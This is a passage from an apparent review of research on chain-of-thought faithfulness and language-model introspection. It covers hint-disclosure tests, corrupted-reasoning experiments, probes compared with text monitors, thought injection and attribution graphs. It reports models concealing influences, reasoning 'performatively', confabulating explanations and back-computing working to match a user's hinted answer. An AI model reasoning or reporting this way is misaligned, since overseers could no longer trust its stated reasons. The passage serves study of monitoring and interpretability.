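A hint can even change the process that the researcher wants to study. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 100 accounts of personal disputes in which most readers had blamed the writer. They tested the model with and without a hint that the writer was not at fault. It judged the writer not at fault 95% of the time with the hint and 37% of the time without it. At least one written step clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer in 58% of responses without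 the hint, but in only 15% with it. The hint had largely settled the answer before the model wrote anything. A disclosure rate measured with a hint therefore applies to a model that is following one, and the same model may reason quite differently without it.

There are two reasons not to dismiss hint experiments altogether. Real files do contain notes such as "approved by the chief engineer", and the user may not know which notes matter. Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined chains of thought written in response to ordinary prompts, and Young reports that these too were often unfaithful. Young credits them with separating the question of whether a model discloses a hint from the question of whether its reasoning is faithful in general. Researchers can't answer the second question from a disclosure rate alone.

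### Predicting a model from its explanations

Explanations that leave things out may still help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by having other models predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. For every model studied, the explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible improvement. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

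Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations models give users. Larger models were not consistently better at explaining themselves once they passed a modest level of ability, and more reasoning brought only limited gains.

This result is compatible with low disclosure rates. Suppose the footbridge model judges designs by their title pages but says it approves those with strong girders. Most designs with professional title pages do have strong girders, so anyone who believed the explanation would usually predict the model's verdict correctly, but would be wrong about a weak bridge with a professional title page. A prediction test averages over many cases, while a hint test picks out those in which the stated reason and the real cause would lead to different verdicts. A gain in prediction is therefore good evidence that explanations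 help people predict how a model will usually behave. But the engineer needs to know about the one weak bridge, and she can learn little about it from a good average.

### Cutting and corrupting the written steps

The second design keeps the question the same and alters the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer with half of its chain removed, the answer did not depend on the missing half. Young describes their main finding as large variation from task to task, which suggests that faithfulness is not a fixed property of a model.

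Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, investigated why tasks differ. They began with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Suppose the line "the girders can carry 40 tonnes" in a chain of thought about the footbridge is changed to 90 tonnes. The model might continue as if the figure were still 40, or it might write that the figure is wrong and correct it. It might also use the 90 and reach the wrong verdict, which is the only case where the altered step determines the answer.

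The table shows how often the planted error led to a wrong answer. GSM8K consists of school word problems in arithmetic.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma answered 86.5% of GSM8K questions correctly, 74.8% of MMLU questions and 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. So the harder the task was for this model, the more its answer depended on the text. This fits the argument that a model needs to write when a problem is too long for one pass. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, passed on far fewer errors than the other two on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, though slightly more than Gemma on GSM8K.

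Jia and Mu had corrupted numbers in the GSM8K problems and statements in the others, so the kind of corruption might have caused the difference. To check, they inserted false statements into GSM8K solutions, and only 6.5% of the errors led to wrong answers. When they corrupted numbers in a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% did. In their statistical model, difficulty accounts for nearly all the explained variation. But the kind of corruption mattered a good deal within the harder arithmetic task, where false statements led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time. The best-controlled comparison is within MMLU, where every subject had the same format and kind of corruption. The share of errors that led to wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

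The trend looks weaker when people check the labels, but it doesn't reverse. In a random sample, two people judged that the model had followed the planted error in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They put the figure at 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K. Some of the supposed errors were answers that were scored incorrectly.

A model can ignore a planted error even if its original reasons were true. It may have worked out the right number internally, written it down accurately and then not needed to read it back. Jia and Mu accept this. Their test measures how strongly the written steps constrain the answer, not whether those steps describe the computation that produced them.

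### Reading the text alongside the model's state

A researcher can also leave the chain of thought intact and compare each step with the answer the model is heading towards. Boppana and colleagues did this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, using the three methods mentioned earlier. They took multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA.

- *Probes* predicted the model's final answer from its activations up to a given point. Ordinary probes, which read one position at a time, did little better than chance. The probes that worked learned which positions to weight most heavily and combined information from all of them.
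- *Forced answers* cut the chain off at the same point and made the model choose an option.
- *A text monitor*, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the words written so far and said which answer they pointed to. It could reply "N/A" if they did not yet settle on one, which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

If the probe can predict the final answer long before the monitor can, the model is still writing as if the question were open when it has in effect settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative* and measure it by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises along the chain of thought. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 90% to 98% while the monitor's rises from 45% to 95%, the probe gains 0.08 and the monitor gains 0.50. The score is the difference, 0.42. It would be zero if both rose at the same rate.

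| Model and questions | Probe against text monitor | Forced answers against text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU mainly tests recall. For one question about what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

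The measure compares rates of increase, so a score near zero does not mean that the text reveals everything. The score would be zero even if a probe stayed ten points ahead of the monitor throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes did stay somewhat ahead.

The same models may therefore need their chains of thought for some questions and not for others. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 give further evidence. On MMLU, probes could usually predict the largest model's final answer from the start of the chain, but they could predict the smallest model's only in the second half. Questions that the large model could answer from memory were hard enough that the small one had to work them out.

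Boppana and colleagues also tested whether apparent doubt in the text was genuine. They looked for steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. One MMLU question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The model at first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38 it noted the difference between the versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

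In responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, 2.0% of the steps expressed a change of mind, compared with 4.5% in other responses. That difference is less striking than the paper's summary, which states that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's readings. The link is weaker still at the level of single steps. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS tended to express a change of mind before the shift. Expressions of doubt are more common when the answer is still unsettled, but a reader can't take a particular "wait" as a sign that the model has just changed its answer.

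None of the three methods shows why a model favours an answer. A probe might show that the footbridge model favoured "safe" from the first word, but not whether it had recognised a well-known sound design or responded to the title page. The methods also show only that the later text left the answer unchanged, so they could barely distinguish a model that checks a correct first impression from one that merely pads out its response.

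### Which steps change the answer

Most steps in a chain of thought may not matter, even when the chain as a whole does. Du and colleagues measure a step's importance by how much it changes the probability that the model will reach the answer it finally gave. They stop the chain just before the step, let the model finish 50 times and count how often it reaches that answer. They then repeat this from just after the step. The difference between the two rates is the step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning.

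While solving a competition geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks questioning its own work. The first, about whether it had set up the problem incorrectly, had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The second, about whether the coordinates of point A were wrong, led it to find a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

With its long reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-1.7B wrote chains in which only 1.8% of the steps clearly changed the probability of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Easy problems had fewer of these steps than hard ones, in line with Jia and Mu's results. With the long mode on, the model did better mainly because more of its responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onward. The share of such responses rose from 24% to 61%.

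Du and colleagues then asked whether a reader could pick out the important steps, using language models as the readers. Without special training, even the best model scored only a ninth of the maximum that the measurement noise allowed. Training on examples helped mostly with responses that ended in a wrong answer, where the readers reached about half of the possible score, compared with 10% to 20% on correct responses. Du and colleagues note that the better result may be partly an artefact, because many wrong responses produce the wrong answer only at the end, and a reader can learn to mark the last step.

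A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage near zero. Suppose a proof needs a certain lemma, and the model would write that lemma nearly every time it reached this point. Writing it then makes the answer hardly any more likely than it already was, even though the proof might be invalid without it. So advantage identifies the steps where the outcome was in doubt, but is a poor guide to which steps an argument requires.

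Readers have similar trouble when they judge whole chains of thought. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling faithful chains from unfaithful ones, using labels from earlier researchers. On chains written by a Qwen3 model, a language model that read only the text had a balanced accuracy between 0.44 and 0.67 across five sets of questions. Guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that used the Qwen3 model's activations averaged 0.75. It was trained on the earlier researchers' labels, so any mistakes in them would affect both its training and its score.

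### A path from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use a simple model to describe both kinds of experiment. When a language model writes its answer (A), it can attend to both the prompt (P) and its chain of thought (C). Information from the prompt can therefore reach the answer through the chain of thought (P → C → A) or directly (P → A). On this account, when a chain of thought is faithful, the information goes through it, which involves three requirements.

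*Sufficiency* means that the chain of thought (C) leaves little doubt about the answer (A). The entropy H(A | C), which measures the remaining uncertainty, is then low. If someone who read only the chain would give "safe" a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. At 99%, it is about 0.08 bits.

*Completeness* means that someone who knows the chain of thought would learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that the prompt P adds about the answer A once the chain of thought C is known. Suppose the footbridge model writes the same load calculation whether or not the title page is in the prompt, but answers "safe" only when it is. Someone who read only the calculation couldn't tell which answer the model gave, but someone who also saw the prompt could, so the chain is incomplete. Hint experiments test for failures of this kind.

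*Necessity* means that changing the chain of thought changes the answer. Reading the chain can't establish this, because a chain may fit the answer perfectly and still play no part in producing it. Researchers can test for it directly by cutting or corrupting steps and checking whether the answer changes.

The three requirements are independent. A proof may be sufficient to determine the answer even if the model took that answer from the prompt. A chain of thought may be necessary but incomplete if the model relies on it for one part of a problem and on a hint for another.

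To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues gave the chain of thought to a different model and calculated how uncertain it was about the answer. For the other two, they blocked the answer's attention to either the prompt or the chain and recorded how the probabilities shifted. They also calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each part of the text. They checked these measures on Qwen3-8B, which disclosed answer-changing hints 89.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which disclosed them 54.3% of the time. The measures based on entropy and sensitivity ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected, but the necessity measure based on blocking attention ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. This is a weak test, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time.

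The path model also suggests a way to train models to disclose more. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to follow the hint and seldom mentioned it. In one alternative, where only the tokens in the chain of thought contributed directly to changes in the weights, the model mentioned the hint much more often and did better when the hint was wrong. A larger model trained this way on mathematics without hints followed wrong hints about as often as one trained normally, but its chain of thought showed the influence about 90% of the time. At least in these small models, then, training is part of the reason they don't mention hints.

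A chain of thought can meet all three requirements and still omit what produced the answer. Suppose the title page leads the model to expect a sound bridge, so it uses generous figures in its load calculation. The calculation ends in "safe", and the model copies that word into its answer. The chain determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and changing the chain would change the answer. But the chain never mentions the title page. If the engineer altered only the written steps, she would see the answer change with the figures and might conclude that the title page played no part. To discover its influence, she would have to remove the page and have the model redo the whole calculation.

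## Tests of what models can report about themselves

The engineer could also ask the model whether the title page affected its verdict. The answer is useful only if models report such things accurately, and researchers can check that only if they already know the truth. They therefore plant or measure a fact about a model, ask the model about it, and compare its answer with the fact. Psychologists have tested people this way since the 1970s, and their results explain why the tests on models need so many controls.

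### What people can report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

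Another experiment they described compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Participants judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. Participants' reports of how much each fact had influenced them bore almost no relation to its actual effect, except when they judged her intelligence. The reports did match the guesses of people who had not seen the file and only considered how such facts might affect a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by applying common beliefs about what causes what. Such an explanation can still be right if the belief happens to fit the case.

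Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many of the others explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and his explanation was a *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding account of causes or events that did not occur.

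### Information that an outsider lacks

The job applicant experiment shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of self-knowledge. If an outsider can guess the answer just as well, the person may be guessing too. A model has *privileged access* to its own states if it has information about them that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

Researchers disagree about whether a report has to meet this standard. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding one: a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In their example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

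*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more variety. Models usually reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026). They were judging the style of the sentence, and were no more accurate than chance or than another model that read the same text.

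### Predicting one's own answers

A model might be able to predict its own answers without being able to report why it gives them. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict properties of their answers, such as whether an answer would be odd or even, or what its second character would be. The models had to make these predictions without a chain of thought. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

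Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own answers, and trained GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were more accurate than GPT-4o's by 17 percentage points. When they trained a model to behave differently, its predictions changed to match, though they had not trained it on facts about the new behaviour. The models were poor at predicting long answers, such as stories, and the skill did not carry over to related tasks.

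Binder and colleagues note that *self-simulation* could explain the advantage. A model may begin to compute its answer internally and read off the second character. It would then use information that the outsider lacks, but only information about the answer. The footbridge model could predict that it would write "safe" without having any information about what caused that answer.

Similarity might also give a model an advantage in predicting itself, because similar models predict each other well and a model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for similarity and finds no remaining advantage. It tested knowledge of language in models without special training, so it does not refute Binder and colleagues' result, but it suggests that models need such training before they show much of this ability.

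### Reporting a trained preference

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied what drives a model's choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of the same kind, such as two flats for Macbeth. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature of the options, and chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

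Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height, and the flats are equal in other respects. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.5 for area and 0.9 for height, and flat B scores 0.4 and 0.1. Their totals are

A: 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = 4

B: 80 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.1 = 28

so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the low ceiling. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character and never showed them the weights. From the models' later choices, they worked out which weights the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights.

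| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the preference training, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, from a study by Morris and colleagues. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. For new characters, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model.

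These reports cannot come from common beliefs about flats, because the weights were random. The models also could not read their earlier choices, which were in other conversations. But Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models a fact about Macbeth that they later recalled, much as a person can know she is impatient without watching herself decide. An outsider could also estimate the weights by collecting enough choices, as the researchers did.

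In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a common cause behind the choices and the reports. They trained Qwen3 models in the same way and found that good choices came long before good reports. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose well without learning to report, and two of them ended with reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth.

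Where a preference is located in the network seems to affect how accurately the model can report it. In the later version of the large model, the preferences had moved to earlier layers, perhaps where the parts of the network that produce verbal reports could use them. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a model that had reported inaccurately, and its reports became markedly more accurate. They also estimated how much each part of a model's added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two sets of contributions was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones.

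This is better evidence than a correlation between words and behaviour, because it suggests that the same stored preference produces both. However, all the accurate models were derived from the later version of the large model and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions could contribute to the gap.

### Accurate reports that bypass their subject

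A report can be accurate and still not depend on the state it describes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internal representations and mechanisms, and concluded that a model can explain its own internals better than other models can. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own activations, while another model first has to learn to translate them.

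In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose a simpler target, whose true value they knew exactly. They trained models to state, for example, how active a particular neuron was at the word "hello". After ordinary training, the reports closely followed the true values on new text. They then replaced the neuron's value with another number while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, and for words well before the question, the reports were almost unrelated to the new value.

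A model can learn to report a neuron's value without using that value, a problem called *causal bypass*. For example, if a neuron is active on words for colours, the model can learn to report a high value whenever it reads "red". Its reports will be correct until someone changes the neuron's value without changing the word. Tang and colleagues addressed this by making such changes during training and rewarding the model for reporting the altered value. The resulting models did better on altered values and on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, but the skill did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training set.

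This result casts some doubt on any test that checks only accuracy. Plunkett and colleagues' models could have learned the preference and its description as two separate facts. Atkinson and colleagues' internal comparison is a reason to think that at least some models did not learn them separately.

### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the internal state of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed. He set four criteria for a report.

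- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
- *Internality*: the state affects the report inside the model, and the model does not infer it by reading its own earlier words.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers something about its state before describing it. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may only have given in to an urge to write the word.

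To inject a thought, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model he might inject a thought, added this difference to its activations on some trials, and asked what it detected. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

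Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it say yes. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and notes that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. Much of what the model added, such as its claim that the thought felt intrusive, may be confabulation.

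### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh and colleagues argue that calling results like these "introspection" overstates what they show. They agree that a test of introspection must require privileged access, but they say it must also require *second-order computation*, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations rather than merely using them. They add this condition because every answer a model gives depends on its activations, even when it is only judging whether a film review is positive, which is not considered introspection.

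Singh and colleagues first examined tests that seem to require privileged access but do not. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, shown the model some labelled examples and asked it to label the rest. The model succeeded, but simple classifiers given only its input, before any layer had processed it, did at least as well, so its success need not reflect knowledge of its own activations. When Singh and colleagues instead defined the groups by a direction in the activations that had no link to meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

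The same thing happened in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model had to predict how strongly it represented a fact it knew when the prompt contradicted that fact. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time. The classifier had learned from many more examples than the model, so the comparison of their skill isn't fair. But the classifier's score shows that a system can do this well on the test without any access to the model's state.

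Lindsey's experiment requires privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass by detecting that something is odd, without registering that anyone has altered its activations. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but filled the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with [concept]." They could not test Claude, so they used open models. When the only answer options were an injected thought or nothing, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11% of real injection trials but in 48% of trials with the obsessive prompt.

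Adding "prompt manipulation" as a third option did not solve the problem. These answers came from Llama 3.1 70B under one wording of the question.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model can partly distinguish the two, since it reports an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt. But after a real injection, it is about as likely to report a manipulated prompt as an injection. In the main version of the experiment, Singh and colleagues got the best detection from this model by injecting at its second layer, very close to the input, while Lindsey's best layer was deep in the network. Injecting so early may have made injections harder to distinguish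 from changes in the text, so the result may not apply to Claude.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, question a different part of the claim, arguing that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept, and often guess a common word.

### Where the change happened

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could locate an injected concept, which requires more than detecting that something is odd. The researchers gave models a text with ten marked words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The text stayed the same, and the model had to name the position in the first token of its reply. Three open models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When no concept was injected,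 two of them correctly answered "none" in almost 90% of trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 63%, and in 13% under one way of labelling the positions.

Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two small groups of attention heads, the units that move information between positions. *Gate heads* influence whether the model reports any change, and *router heads* help select the position it reports. When they made the router heads attend to a different word, the models tended to name that word's position. When they reset the gate heads to their normal state, the models mostly stopped reporting a position, even if the router heads still carried the information.

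These reports clearly depend on the planted change. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the accuracy would be lower for concepts in general. They also argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection, because noticing an unusual internal state is a way of having access to it. Singh and colleagues would want evidence that the model represents the state as its own. Their counterexample is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" should mean, and both sides can agree that some models report some artificial changes to their activations.

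Models appear to find it harder to control their internal states than to detect them. Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the model a score computed from its activations by a hidden rule. A model with good access to its own states might have learned to raise the score. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the effects were small and inconsistent.

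### States, preferences and causes

An accurate report of an internal state shows what a model is representing, but not whether that state affected its answer. The footbridge model could correctly report that its activations contained the idea of a professional title page, even if it had used the loads to reach its verdict. The experiments with injected concepts tested this kind of report, and only for states that researchers had put there.

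A stable preference comes closer to explaining an answer. If the model reports that it gives great weight to title pages, and tests confirm this, the engineer has reason to suspect that the title page influenced the answer in her own case. But a general habit may not explain a single answer. The load figures in this file, for example, may have been so alarming that the title page made no difference. Plunkett and colleagues averaged each model's reports over ten prompts, which gave a steadier estimate of the preference but removed anything specific to one decision.

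To learn how the model reached its belief about the bridge, the engineer needs it to report what caused that particular answer. The hint experiments are relevant, but they measure whether a model mentions a hint unprompted, not whether it could identify the cause of its answer if asked. Models also misdescribe how they do simple arithmetic.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to a test. He showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then wrote the reply himself, for example "bread", as if the model had produced it. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident, so it did better than most people who were given the wrong photograph. Lindsey then repeated the trial but planted the concept "bread" in the model's activations from before the reply. This time, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. Planting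 an unrelated concept, or planting "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect. The model therefore relied partly on its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant the word.

But when the model accepted the word "bread", it also made up a reason for having thought of it, though the real cause was the planted pattern. In one example it backed away from the reason as too strange, and in another it confidently stated a more plausible one. A model may thus have some access to whether it intended an answer, but none to why.

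A direct test of whether a model can report what caused its answers would need many individual answers for which researchers had established the deciding factor by experiment. The researchers would ask the model what decided each answer, then ask a second model that had seen only the file and the answer. If the second model named the right factor as often as the first, the first would have shown no more self-knowledge than the people who judged the job applicant.

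## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have the footbridge model's weights can record its activations while it reads the file, work out which of them contributed to its verdict of "safe", and change those to see whether the verdict changes. Asking the model why it gave that verdict only produces more text to check. Boppana and colleagues did part of this work with probes, which showed which answer a model favoured but not how it reached that answer. To learn how, researchers have to recover the intermediate steps.

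### From activations to a graph

Single neurons are hard to interpret as steps in a model's reasoning because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This may be because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a five-step method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, through a more readable copy of it.

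1. Train a replacement for the small neural networks in the model's layers. The replacement has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time, and it learns to reproduce what the original networks do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, call this component a cross-layer transcoder.
2. Label the features by looking at passages that activate them. A feature that is active wherever a text concerns Texas gets the label "Texas".
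3. Run the copy on one prompt, using the original model's attention patterns. Wherever the copy's activations differ from the original's, add an *error node* to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show how much the copy has missed.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. Delete those that contribute little and group those with related meanings. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
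5. Return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first have identified the state. The attribution graph contained a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin", as well as a shortcut that bypassed "Texas". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

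A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento", so the model must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that step and how much on the memorised link.

The method guarantees some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention. Researchers hold the activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so features in those layers must respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

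The researchers also studied how the model writes a rhyming couplet. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to find the rhyme only at the end. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the final word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. In the others, their copy of the model may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

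"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples are the successes. Even those graphs capture only a small part of the computation. Because the copy used to build a graph borrows the original model's attention patterns, the graph cannot explain why the model attended to one passage and not another. For the footbridge file, a graph might show that the title page contributed to "safe" but not why the model gave that page so much attention.

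### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two pathways at once when it correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5. This differs from the method schoolchildren learn, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

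When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the school method, including the carried 1. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The model probably learned it from the many descriptions of addition in its training text, whereas the pathways developed because they helped the model give correct answers. An outsider who knew nothing about the model would have given the same explanation, just as outsiders' guesses matched the reports of Nisbett and Wilson's participants.

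The two methods always give the same answer, so no list of correct sums could distinguish them, but the right intervention inside the model could. Suppose researchers could change the model's internal result for 6 + 9 from 15 to 5. The school method would lose the carried 1 and give 85. The model's two pathways would still give 95, because the last digit would still be 5 and the estimate would not have changed.

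The finding applies to a model that answers without writing out its working. If a model first writes "carry the 1" in its chain of thought, it may well use those words to reach its answer.

### Working backwards from a hint

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the model wrote its working before its answer, but the working was still misleading. A user gives the model a calculation that is too hard for it to do in a single pass, along with their own answer. Suppose the task is to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the user suggests 4. The model cannot work out the cosine, so it divides 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It then writes that the cosine is 0.8, as if it had calculated this, multiplies by 5 and confirms the user's answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes the model as settling on the final number and then finding steps that lead to it.

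If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model would probably answer 3, so the answer depends on the written figure. But that figure came from the hint, just as the generous load figures in the earlier footbridge example came from the title page.

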